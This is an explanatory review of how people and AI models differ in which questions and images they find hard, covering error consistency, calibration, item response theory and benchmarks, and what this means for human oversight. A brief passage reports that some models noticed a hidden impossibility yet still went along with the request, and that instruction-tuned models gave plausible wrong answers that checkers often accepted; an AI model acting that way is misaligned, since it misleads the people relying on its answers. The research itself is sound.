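# What People and AI Models Find Hard: How Their Judgements of Difficulty Differ and What This Means for Human Oversight

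## What it means for a task to be hard for a person or a model

The difficulty of a task depends on who attempts it. Test designers have long measured how hard a question is for people by counting how many get it wrong, and AI researchers now do the same for models, the trained programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and coding assistants. The questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. This difference matters for human oversight, in which people monitor, check or override what an AI system does. An overseer with limited time has to guess where the system is likely to be wrong, and would naturally guess that it goes wrong where a person would.

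That guess can fail in either direction. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 544 elementary prompts, is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but the paper reports that models from several companies get it wrong. *FlowBench* (2026) gives examples of the reverse, using questions about where things are in a scene after something has moved. On questions about whether objects were within a given distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was right 85.6% of the time. People scored only 54% when the movement changed which object was nearer the viewer, and every wrong answer was the one that had been right before the move.

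Neither case shows how common such items are. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so their collection over-represents failures. In *FlowBench*, people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Three gaps

People use the single term "the difficulty gap" for at least three gaps between humans and AI, and a person can close one without narrowing the others.

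Human difficulty and model difficulty differ. Human difficulty is how often people in a stated group fail an item (a single question, image or task), or a stand-in for this such as the time they need. Model difficulty is how often a given model, or a group of models, fails the item over repeated attempts. Both are based on performance, not on anyone's judgement of how hard the item is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with medical students on questions from the US medical licensing examination. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were ones that more than nine in ten models got right.

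There is also a gap between what a model judges to be hard and what it gets wrong. Perceived difficulty is how hard a person or a model judges an item to be, whether or not they fail it. Li and colleagues asked models to rate the difficulty of exam questions and checked whether each model gave higher ratings to the questions it failed. Their score is the probability that a failed question has a higher rating than a solved one, so random ratings would score 0.5 on average. The models averaged 0.56, and GPT-5, the best of these 2025 models, reached 0.67. This is an imperfect test of self-knowledge because the models were rating difficulty for students and could see the correct answer.

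The tasks people expect a model to fail can also differ from the ones it does fail. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts with this gap in mind, including only those where a failure would look absurd given what else the model can do. Once an overseer learns that models miscount mugs, the failure no longer surprises them, but counting mugs is as easy for people and as hard for the model as before.

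Even the claim that something is easy for people needs checking. In early 2026 a riddle spread online: I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for a company that sells access to such models, starts by assuming that any human sees this at once. He then had a polling platform ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than he says he had expected.

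### Measures for people

The error rate is the most direct measure of human difficulty, but its reliability depends on the group tested. Each medical question in Li and colleagues' study came with results from more than 300 students. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested only three people, alongside six models, on 85 visual tasks. The people averaged 96.1%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Three people are enough to establish a gap of that size but far too few to rank the items by difficulty, because each item's error rate can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one.

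Response time helps measure difficulty when almost everyone succeeds. People solved 94.1% of the spatial puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026) and took 33.1 seconds on average, so time could still distinguish quick puzzles from laborious ones when the error rate could not. But an easy question can take a long time because it is long to read, and a hard one can take little time because someone gives up immediately.

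Disagreement among annotators, the people who label data for training and testing AI, is easy to compute when several of them have labelled the same item. But annotators may disagree either because an item is hard or because it has no settled answer. They may also all agree and be wrong, as could easily happen on the *FlowBench* questions where every error was the same.

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. This gives a measure for one person on one item, whereas error rates and disagreement require many people. A weakness well known in education research is that people base these reports on heuristic cues rather than on actual success (Hoch et al., 2023). Expert ratings are popular because they need no test-takers, but their weakness is that the expert already knows the answer. Wunderlich's guess about the car wash was a judgement of this kind.

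### Measures for models

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random, so one attempt is weak evidence of how hard it finds the question. When Wunderlich asked each of 53 models once, 11 correctly chose driving. When he asked each of them ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. One model that had been right on the single try failed all ten repeats, and another that had been wrong got six out of ten. Stronger models are also inconsistent. The top five in *Humanity's First Exam* solved 96% to 98% of prompts on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when success required consistent answers over repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt.

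Even when a question is repeated many times, a model's error rate depends on the prompt and on the reasoning budget, the amount of text the model may generate to work on a problem before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran a version of the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the bare question, the model was never right. With instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding, it was right 85% of the time. Adding context about the user and the car raised that to 95%, and the model was right every time only with the prompt that combined everything Jo tried.

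An error rate also doesn't show why a model failed. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, choosing ones that elicit failures. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1, one of the 12 models they tested, noticed the impossibility but still went along with the request. An error rate counts these failures the same way as those where the model didn't notice the impossibility.

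Researchers can use output probabilities to estimate difficulty without repeated runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can measure how strongly it favours a wrong answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) did this for the car wash problem at 100 metres, forcing an immediate answer. Six of seven models favoured walking on all six phrasings, with average odds from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. But a forced answer may differ from what the model writes when it has room to reason. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on every phrasing, yet it chose driving once in ten in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different wording and distances, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they are a reason not to treat output probabilities and repeated runs as interchangeable measures.

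A third approach is to call an item hard if many models fail it. The result depends heavily on which models are included. In *HG-Bench* (2026), a test of locating handwritten answers on homework pages, nine models all failed the same 115 of 500 samples. A model trained specifically for that task then passed 68 of those 115. Strong models may also differ in which tasks they find hard. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering, the task scores of the two leading models correlated at only 0.42 (where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six.

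The most technical of the measures is pointwise V-information, which *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced. The V stands for a family of models. The idea is to ask how much the input helps a model of that family to reach the right answer, compared with having no input at all. In bits:

PVI = log₂(probability of the right answer given the input) − log₂(probability of the right answer given an empty input)

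In a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, a model without the input can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the input raises the probability of the right answer to 0.9, the item scores about 0.85 bits and counts as easy. If the input misleads the model and the probability falls to 0.25, the item scores −1 bit and counts as hard. *Data Checklist* (2024) also explains that comparing against an empty input removes what the model could have guessed from how common each answer is. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) extended the measure to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. However, the score applies only to one model family and one dataset, and a word that gives away the answer raises it as much as understanding the question would.

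### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to their own answer being correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest. If 45 of the 50 answers at 90% are right and 30 of the 50 at 60% are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that 35 are right in each half. Average confidence is still 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the model looks nearly calibrated overall. But the answers at 90% are now wrong as often as the answers at 60%, so an overseer who checks only the 60% answers will find no more errors, on average, than one who checks 50 answers at random.

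A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives 75% confidence for every answer and gets 75 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 25 errors. Oversight depends most on confidence being lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

A model can be accurate at a task and still be poor at judging which of its answers are right. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a test in which 19 models had to tell real faces from generated ones, using 210 portraits from an earlier study of people. By June 2026 the best models were level with adults in their twenties and thirties, but the models' confidence was still largely uninformative about whether a given verdict was right.

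### The formula that gives everyone the same order

Test designers usually express difficulty through item response theory, a statistical model in which success depends on the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version has one parameter per item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. A solver of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, because the difference is 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2, the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. A stronger solver, of ability 3, has a 95% chance on the first item and a 73% chance on the second.

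Both solvers find the second item harder, and so would any other solver, because a change in ability raises or lowers the chances of success on all items together and cannot reverse their order. This assumption may not hold when the solvers include both people and models. If people succeed on item A 73% of the time and on item B 27% of the time, and a model does the opposite, A would have to be both easier and harder than B, so no pair of difficulty values can fit both results. More complex versions let the order differ between weak and strong solvers, but as long as they use a single scale of ability, two equally able solvers must still share one order.

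Li and colleagues got around this by fitting the formula to their 21 models alone, as if the models were a class of students, and comparing the resulting difficulties with the real students' results. In psychometrics, an item that breaks the common order shows differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines this as people of equal ability in different groups having systematically different chances of answering an item correctly. The mug question looks like an extreme case, with people as one group and models as the other. However, applying the definition requires deciding which people and models are equally able. That takes a set of items that work the same way for both groups, and it's not obvious which items those would be.

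### Asking the question of single items

*On the Perception of Difficulty*, a short workshop paper by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), raises the problem of difficulty for individual items. It distinguishes objective difficulty, which might be measured by the number of features a task has, from perceived difficulty, and it distinguishes the difficulty of a whole task from that of one instance. It also separates confidence, the probability that a given decision is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of probability over all possible answers.

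They object that researchers measure people and models differently. Researchers use a model's own output probabilities, but for people they use a crowd's average performance or disagreement, which loses information about each individual. A model has also learned from training how common each answer is, which participants usually don't know.

To illustrate, they used ImageNet-16H, the only one of three public image datasets they considered that records how sure each person was. They coded low, medium and high confidence as 0, 0.5 and 1, briefly trained an image classifier on the same data, and compared it with people on ten randomly chosen images. Three images had the same success rate but very different confidence. On two of them, the classifier's confidence was low while people's was medium to high. People also differed a good deal from one another on almost every image.

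Ten images can show that such cases exist, but little else. If two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 over ten items, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to about 0.86, which covers anything from weak disagreement to strong agreement. The study used only one classifier, with two passes of training. Ratings on a three-step scale also aren't probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

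Spitzer and colleagues meant the ten images as a preliminary to their main study, a proposed experiment in which people and a model would both do two yes-or-no tasks and rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. One task would use images and the other text or tabular data (the paper describes it both ways). Some participants would first see how common each answer is. The researchers hypothesized that this information changes how hard people find single items, that people and models can give the same answer but differ in how hard they find the item, and that people with different cognitive styles differ from one another. No results from the main study appear to have come out since.

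A later paper has more data on which signals of difficulty go together. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, sort the signals by whether they come from people or from models, and by whether they depend on the task:

| | Independent of the task | Dependent on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Sentence length, rare words, readability scores | Disagreement among annotators |
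| Model | Perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) | Confidence, correctness and loss during training |

They computed these for sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all small and old by now. Sentence length correlated with grammatical complexity at 0.71, and the age at which people learn a text's words correlated with its readability score at −0.58. Most other correlations among the surface features were weak. Together, the task-independent features explained less than 5% of the variation in annotators' disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in any of the models' training signals.

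Annotators' disagreement correlated with the models' confidence, correctness and loss. Toborek and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the labels. When annotators disagree about a sentence, its official label is doubtful, and a model that fails to predict that label may not have found the sentence hard. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily show that people and models find the same things hard.

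### Two statistical traps

Most comparisons of human and model difficulty produce a correlation between two lists of item scores. Two features of the data can raise or lower that correlation substantially without any change in how people or models work.

Noise lowers the measured correlation between human and model difficulty. If a model fails an item half the time, ten runs estimate its error rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, so chance alone will change the order of the items. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items. If the true correlation is 0.8, and reliability is 0.8 for the human scores and 0.5 for the model scores, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.51. Li and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5's ratings of exam questions. The average correlation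 with student difficulty was 0.34 for a single set of ratings and 0.47 when they averaged ratings that the model gave while playing students of different levels. They attribute the increase to the averaging out of noise rather than to better role-play.

A wide range of difficulty raises the correlation between human and model difficulty. If a set mixes primary-school sums with olympiad problems, almost any two solvers will appear to agree on what is hard, even if their rankings within each group are unrelated. Narrowing the range lowers the correlation. If it is 0.7 over a full set and a researcher keeps only items from the middle, halving the spread of human difficulty, it drops to about 0.44 under the standard assumptions.

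The range can also shrink because the models find most questions easy. For 75.6% of the medical questions, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. This leaves little variation in difficulty for the models, and the correlation with student difficulty was 0.13. On SAT mathematics, the share of such easy questions was lower, at 54.6%, and the correlation was higher, at 0.39. But on English reading questions from Cambridge tests, the share was lower still, at 35.6%, and the correlation was only 0.31. The large share of easy questions probably explains part of the disagreement between models and students on the medical questions, but it can't explain all of the disagreement elsewhere.

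## Images that people and image classifiers find hard

Researchers can reduce noise and widen the range of difficulty more easily with pictures than with most other material. They can show the same picture to a person and to an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list) and record whether each was right. A volunteer can judge hundreds of pictures, and researchers can distort the pictures by degrees until both people and classifiers make enough errors to compare. The first careful comparisons of what people and models find hard therefore used images.

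### Counting shared errors

If a person and a classifier are both right on 80% of pictures, they may have failed the same fifth of them or entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart. It starts from observed agreement, the share of images on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. Two accurate solvers will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that unrelated errors would produce. The formula is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

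κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. A κ of 1 means the solvers get exactly the same images wrong, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Two solvers who get the same image wrong count as agreeing even if their answers differ.

Suppose two solvers are each right on 80 of 100 images, and are either both right or both wrong on 74. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Each solver fails on 20 images, and both fail on seven of the same images, compared with the four expected by chance.

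Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two solvers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently. In the example, that share is 19%.

Unequal accuracies make κ harder to interpret because they limit how high it can go. If a person is right 95% of the time and a model 75%, κ can't exceed about 0.27, even if the model fails every image the person fails. If one of them is never wrong, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

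### Classifiers fail like other classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, and to answers from people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second. Their largest test used ten people and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For each κ, the last column below shows how many images out of 100 two solvers would both fail if each failed 20.

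| Pair | κ | Shared failures out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 (two networks) | 0.711 | 15 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 9 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 5 |
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 4 |

Networks developed after AlexNet (2012) were more accurate but no closer to people on these images. On line drawings, agreement between people and networks was also close to zero, while agreement between two networks with different designs was 0.793. Silhouettes were the only altered images on which more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

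Part of the gap between people and networks may come from unequal accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so κ between them could be at most about 0.56. Two people usually have closer accuracies, so their κ can be higher.

Sampling error also affects these comparisons. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later comparison of people with 52 models, repeatedly resampling the trials to see how much the scores varied. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Even with 400 trials, the interval for a single κ can be 0.2 wide, and Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials with accuracy around 75%.

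Classifiers have become far more accurate since then. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test from six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They chose distortions that would be rare even in the large web image collections used to train newer models. Nineteen people judged 11,400 pictures in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but the overlap between models' errors and people's was about the same as for older models, with error consistency ranging from 0 to 0.4.

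In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity between models' errors and people's depends on how hard the images are for people. They grouped an existing set of 65 distortion conditions by how much each reduced human accuracy compared with clean images. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, came closest to people on both moderate and severe distortions. Convolutional networks did fairly well on moderate distortions, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero on some severe ones. Vision transformers, a newer design, made the least human-like errors on moderate distortions, although they were often more accurate. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

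In the same study, when a person and a model both misclassified a moderately distorted image, several of the models chose the same wrong class as the person almost as often as a second person did. So some images mislead both people and models, even though the two mostly fail on different ones.

None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Xu and colleagues' paper covers older classifiers and early vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP, so the values may not hold for current chatbots that accept images.

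### Ordinary photographs and crowd workers

A person overseeing a classifier will mostly see undistorted pictures. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of things, from airplanes to trucks. They took thirteen classifier designs that people use when training labels contain errors, trained them on 40,000 images labeled by crowd workers, and tested them on 10,000 more. They treated three sets of crowd labels for the test images as three human annotators. The annotators matched the official labels on 81.9% to 82.8% of images, and the classifiers did so on 84.5% to 90.0%.

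Liu and colleagues then sorted the images by the classifiers' confidence. Human accuracy rose only slightly with confidence, from about 70% to 81% on the fitted line as confidence goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.11. Sorting by how many of the classifiers got an image right gave a slope of 0.08. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on images where the classifiers had low confidence.

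For the classifiers, the slope was 1.00 in both cases and the intercept was zero to 15 decimal places. Measurements are rarely so exact, so these values are probably a by-product of the calculation, and the meaningful result is the low slopes for humans.

Liu and colleagues also sorted images by how hard people found them, using a second dataset with at least 47 labels per image and a record of how long people took. Both people and classifiers were less accurate on images where people were slow or disagreed. An image that is hard for people is therefore more likely to be misclassified, but many of the classifier's failures are on images that people find no harder than the rest.

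The classifiers also tended to make mistakes on the same images. On a balanced set of right and wrong cases, where unrelated results would match 50% of the time, the results of two classifiers matched 59% to 100% of the time, while those of a classifier and a person matched 46% to 49% of the time. This pattern held even though the classifiers had learned from different annotators' labels, and it held when the underlying network design was changed.

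The annotators failed on largely different images from one another, as well as from the classifiers, so the data doesn't support the idea that people share one order of difficulty. The test of how often two solvers made the same mistake found no statistically significant difference between pairs of people and pairs of a person and a classifier (p = 0.97). The annotators' accuracies also suggest that people don't share one order. If their errors were unrelated, at least two of the three would be right on about 92% of images, and their majority vote was right on 91%.

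Combining solvers is more useful when their errors are unrelated. Liu and colleagues first tested this with an ideal combination, which counts as right whenever either member is right. Their simplest classifier scored 85.0% alone, 92.3% when paired with the best available second classifier, and 95.8% when paired with one annotator, although the annotator was less accurate than the second classifier (81.9% against 90.0%). These figures imply an error consistency of about 0.56 between the two classifiers and 0.10 between the first classifier and the annotator.

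In practice, no one knows which member is right, so they also tried using the annotator's answer whenever the classifier's confidence was 0.6 or lower. This raised the plain classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%, about the same as the strongest classifier alone. With one annotator, the strongest classifier rose from 90.0% to 92.7%, which also beat the majority vote of all three annotators. When another classifier supplied the replacement answers instead, it reached 91.1%.

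### Prediction depth and minimum viewing time

Error rates only show whether a network misclassifies an image. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed prediction depth, a measure of how much of the network's processing an image needs. A network processes an image in a series of layers, each producing a new set of numbers that describes the image. After each layer, the researchers find the 30 training images with the most similar numbers and take a vote among their classes. The prediction depth is the first layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer.

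Suppose the network's final answer is "cat". If the vote is "dog" at the input, "cat" after layer one, "dog" after layer two and "cat" from layer three onwards, the prediction depth is three. If every vote from the input onwards is "cat", the prediction depth is zero. Researchers can calculate prediction depth for unlabelled images because it doesn't require the correct answer.

Baldock and colleagues found that the measure was consistent when they retrained a network from a different random start, and fairly consistent between network designs. Answers that settled in early layers were more likely to be correct, and the network had also learned low-depth images early in training. But on some images, many separately trained networks settled early on the same class, and it didn't match the label. A low depth is evidence that other networks would give the same answer, so in these cases a second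 network is less likely to catch the error.

The nearest human counterpart is minimum viewing time, the shortest time an image must appear on a screen for most people to name correctly what it shows. Researchers measure it by flashing the image for different durations. Easy images need only a very short flash, while hard ones take seconds of looking. Like response time, it can show differences in difficulty between images that everyone eventually gets right.

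Viewing time and prediction depth both estimate how much processing an image needs. But a standard network runs every image through all its layers, so prediction depth records the layer at which the answer settled, not how long the network took. Viewing time also depends on people reaching the correct answer, while prediction depth is based on whatever answer the network gives.

Some indirect evidence links viewing time and depth. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on images that people took longer to label, and Baldock and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at greater depth. These two findings don't establish that images needing a longer look also have greater depth. If human time and classifier accuracy had a correlation of −0.5, and classifier accuracy and depth did too, the correlation between time and depth could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Labelling time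 is also only a rough stand-in for viewing time, because it includes deciding and clicking.

A model that reproduces some of the timing of object recognition may not make errors similar to people's. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, reproduces some of the timing with which monkeys recognise objects. But in Geirhos and colleagues' test, its error consistency with people was only 0.066, about the same as that of the ordinary ResNet-50.

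### Bad labels and blurred pictures

A sceptic could say that these results don't show that people and classifiers differ in what they find hard. The official labels may be wrong, or the pictures may be so degraded that everyone is guessing.

Wrong labels can't easily explain why people and classifiers agree so little, because they would mostly push κ up. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a person and a classifier who both see a cat will be counted as making the same error. If two solvers each classify 85% of images correctly and their real errors are unrelated, wrong labels on 5% of the images would raise κ from 0 to about 0.22, provided neither solver happens to give the wrong label. Pictures with two plausible answers are more of a problem, and cue-conflict images are designed to be like this. But line drawings aren't, and agreement on them was also close to zero. For LAION-C,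 Li and colleagues also removed pictures that contained objects from more than one class, and the range of κ was no higher than in earlier work.

Researchers can test the blur objection. If the pictures contained too little information to recognise anything, people would fail at random and wouldn't agree with one another either. Xu and colleagues found this for the most extreme distortions, where human accuracy was at chance, and left those out of their comparison with models. On milder distortions, people agreed with one another well above chance about which images were hard, and models agreed with them less. The LAION-C pictures also keep a good deal of usable information. Extra training on the same distortions raised one model's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into vertical lines, though the model may have used cues that people don't.

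The objection is stronger against Liu and colleagues' results, because there the noise is in the human answers. Crowd workers sometimes click the wrong class because they are rushing or not paying attention, and they do so on both easy and hard images. These mistakes would flatten the relation between human accuracy and model confidence and explain why the three annotators' errors overlapped so little. The slope of 0.11 may therefore understate how much careful people and the classifiers find the same images hard.

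Clean photographs are even harder to study because people and networks rarely get them wrong. Geirhos and colleagues included some, but with only two human observers, and people and networks were each right about 96% of the time. At that accuracy, two solvers with a κ of 0.07 would both be wrong on about four images in 1,000, and two with a κ of 0.33 on about 14.

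## Questions that people and language models find hard

People and classifiers make too few errors on clean photographs for a close comparison, but it is easy to write questions that both people and language models get wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models on questions ranging from simple sums to graduate-level science. The models, which date from 2020 to 2023, included ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM series.

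Five sets of questions tested whether the models could add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions, and rework information, for example by changing the times on an agenda. For four of the sets, Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty from features of the questions, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. For science, they used existing human ratings.

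To put all five sets on one scale, the researchers asked participants, most of them not experts, how likely people were to fail each question. The scale therefore measures perceived difficulty, not how often people fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 scored 35, which means participants would expect about 35% of people to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

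### Easy questions that models still failed

Human expectations predicted the models' errors well. In every combination of model family and question set except BLOOM on addition, models were right less often as the expected human failure rate rose.

But models also failed on questions that people expected to be very easy. In almost every case, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty below which a model could be trusted not to err. After they discounted lucky guesses in science, no LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly in any set. GPT-4 came closest to a safe range, with almost perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. It improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

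These two findings are compatible. If a model gets 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones wrong, its errors follow human difficulty closely, but someone who stops checking the easy questions will accept wrong answers to one in ten of them. An overseer of these models could use human difficulty to predict where errors were more likely, but not to rule them out.

Refusals rarely became much more common as questions got harder, so they didn't show which questions were hard either. Early models often gave no usable answer. Models trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never declined. In a second study, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. Some of the 15 prompt wordings used for each set of questions produced fewer errors than usual on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who picks a wording because it works on hard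 questions may get worse answers to easy ones.

Researchers had already found the link between human difficulty and model errors in much smaller models. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, used answers from about 1,000 crowd workers to estimate the difficulty of 180 sentence pairs and 134 phrases from film reviews. They then trained three neural networks on increasing amounts of data. The networks did better on items that people found easy, and with more data their odds of success rose faster on easy items than on hard ones. Two of the three networks got worse at the hardest film-review phrases as the training data grew.

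Some of those hard phrases have doubtful labels. One was "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", which the dataset labels as negative, although a reader could take it as mild praise. As with annotators' disagreement over sentence pairs, part of the apparent agreement between people and models about what is hard may come from the labels.

Lalor and colleagues found the fastest gains on easy items, while Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4's gains on harder ones. The results probably differ because Lalor and colleagues' networks began with almost no training, whereas GPT-4 replaced a model that already answered many easy questions correctly.

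Zhou and colleagues left out models that use elaborate reasoning techniques and warned that such models might behave differently. Most leading models now reason at length before answering, so it is unclear which of the two findings still holds.

### A national exam for reasoning models

The best test so far uses mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which roughly half a million students take each year. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 664 questions from 2014 to 2025, 339 of which have a published student error rate. These rates come from EBSi, the national educational broadcaster's learning platform, which collects answers from a large share of the students straight after the exam. The exam authority doesn't publish results for individual questions.

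Each model answered the questions in two ways, giving only a final answer or working through the problem first. Scores were much higher with reasoning. GPT-5.1 rose from 8.8% to 93.2% with its largest reasoning budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 13.3% to 87.6%.

Student error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy without reasoning (a correlation of about −0.52) and 18% with reasoning (about −0.42). The exam setters' judgement of difficulty, measured by the points they gave each question, explained only 15% and 5%. Student error rates therefore predicted the models' accuracy better than the setters' judgement did, but both left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

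Differences in format could have weakened the relation, because students chose from five options on many of the questions while the models had to write out an answer. But on the 136 questions that never had options, the models' accuracy fell in much the same way as questions got harder for students. The models could also have memorised answers, since past exams are public, but GPT-5 did no worse on an exam held after its training data ended.

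Student difficulty predicted how much text the models wrote better than it predicted whether they were right. With reasoning switched on, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) correlated with the student error rate at 0.59 and rose by about 102 for each percentage point increase in that rate. But reasoning raised accuracy most on questions of moderate difficulty, even though the models tended to write more on harder ones.

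On some easier questions, reasoning made the answer worse. For example, 38% of students failed a question whose answer was 4. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, got it right when it used little reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, it answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts. Such cases were uncommon. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students failed, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B went from mostly right to mostly wrong on 11. That count compares two separately trained versions of the model. When Park and colleagues used the same version and changed only the prompt, the count fell to three.

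Zhou and colleagues' first finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since questions that are hard for people remain harder for models on average, even when the models reason. Whether their second finding holds now depends on the model and the material. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 99.4% of the 339 exam questions correctly, making about two errors, so it was nearly free of error at every level of difficulty. But leading models still answer the elementary prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* inconsistently, so good results on hard mathematics don't guarantee good results on easy material elsewhere.

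### What the alignment score measures

Two models with the same accuracy could fail on quite different questions, and an overseer would want to know which ones. Park and colleagues propose a score for this, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). It compares the model with students on hard questions, which at least 76% of students failed, and on easy questions, which at most 50% failed.

For each group, they count the questions on which the model's error rate is higher than the students' (worse) and those on which it is lower (better). The sub-cohort fraction (SCF) is the share on which the model is worse:

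SCF = worse / (worse + better)

DRG is the drop in this fraction on hard questions when reasoning is switched on, minus the drop on easy ones:

DRG = (SCF hard, off − SCF hard, on) − (SCF easy, off − SCF easy, on)

A positive DRG means that reasoning did more to bring the model up to the students' level on hard questions than on easy ones.

Park and colleagues illustrate the idea with two models that each solve seven questions out of ten. Model A fails questions that people also find hard and has a DRG of +18 percentage points, while Model B fails easy ones and has a DRG of −4. But if both models have the same starting point, their formula gives Model B the higher DRG.

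Suppose that students fail five of the ten questions 80% of the time and the other five 20% of the time, and that without reasoning both models fail all ten. Every SCF then starts at 1. With reasoning, each model is left with three errors:

| Model | SCF hard, off → on | SCF easy, off → on | DRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which still fails three hard questions | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → 0 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |
| B, which still fails three easy questions | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 |

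Model A gets the lower score even though its errors look more human. If it had already solved all five easy questions without reasoning, the same three errors would give it a DRG of 0.4 − 0 = +0.4. DRG therefore measures where a model improved, and can't be used by itself to locate the remaining errors.

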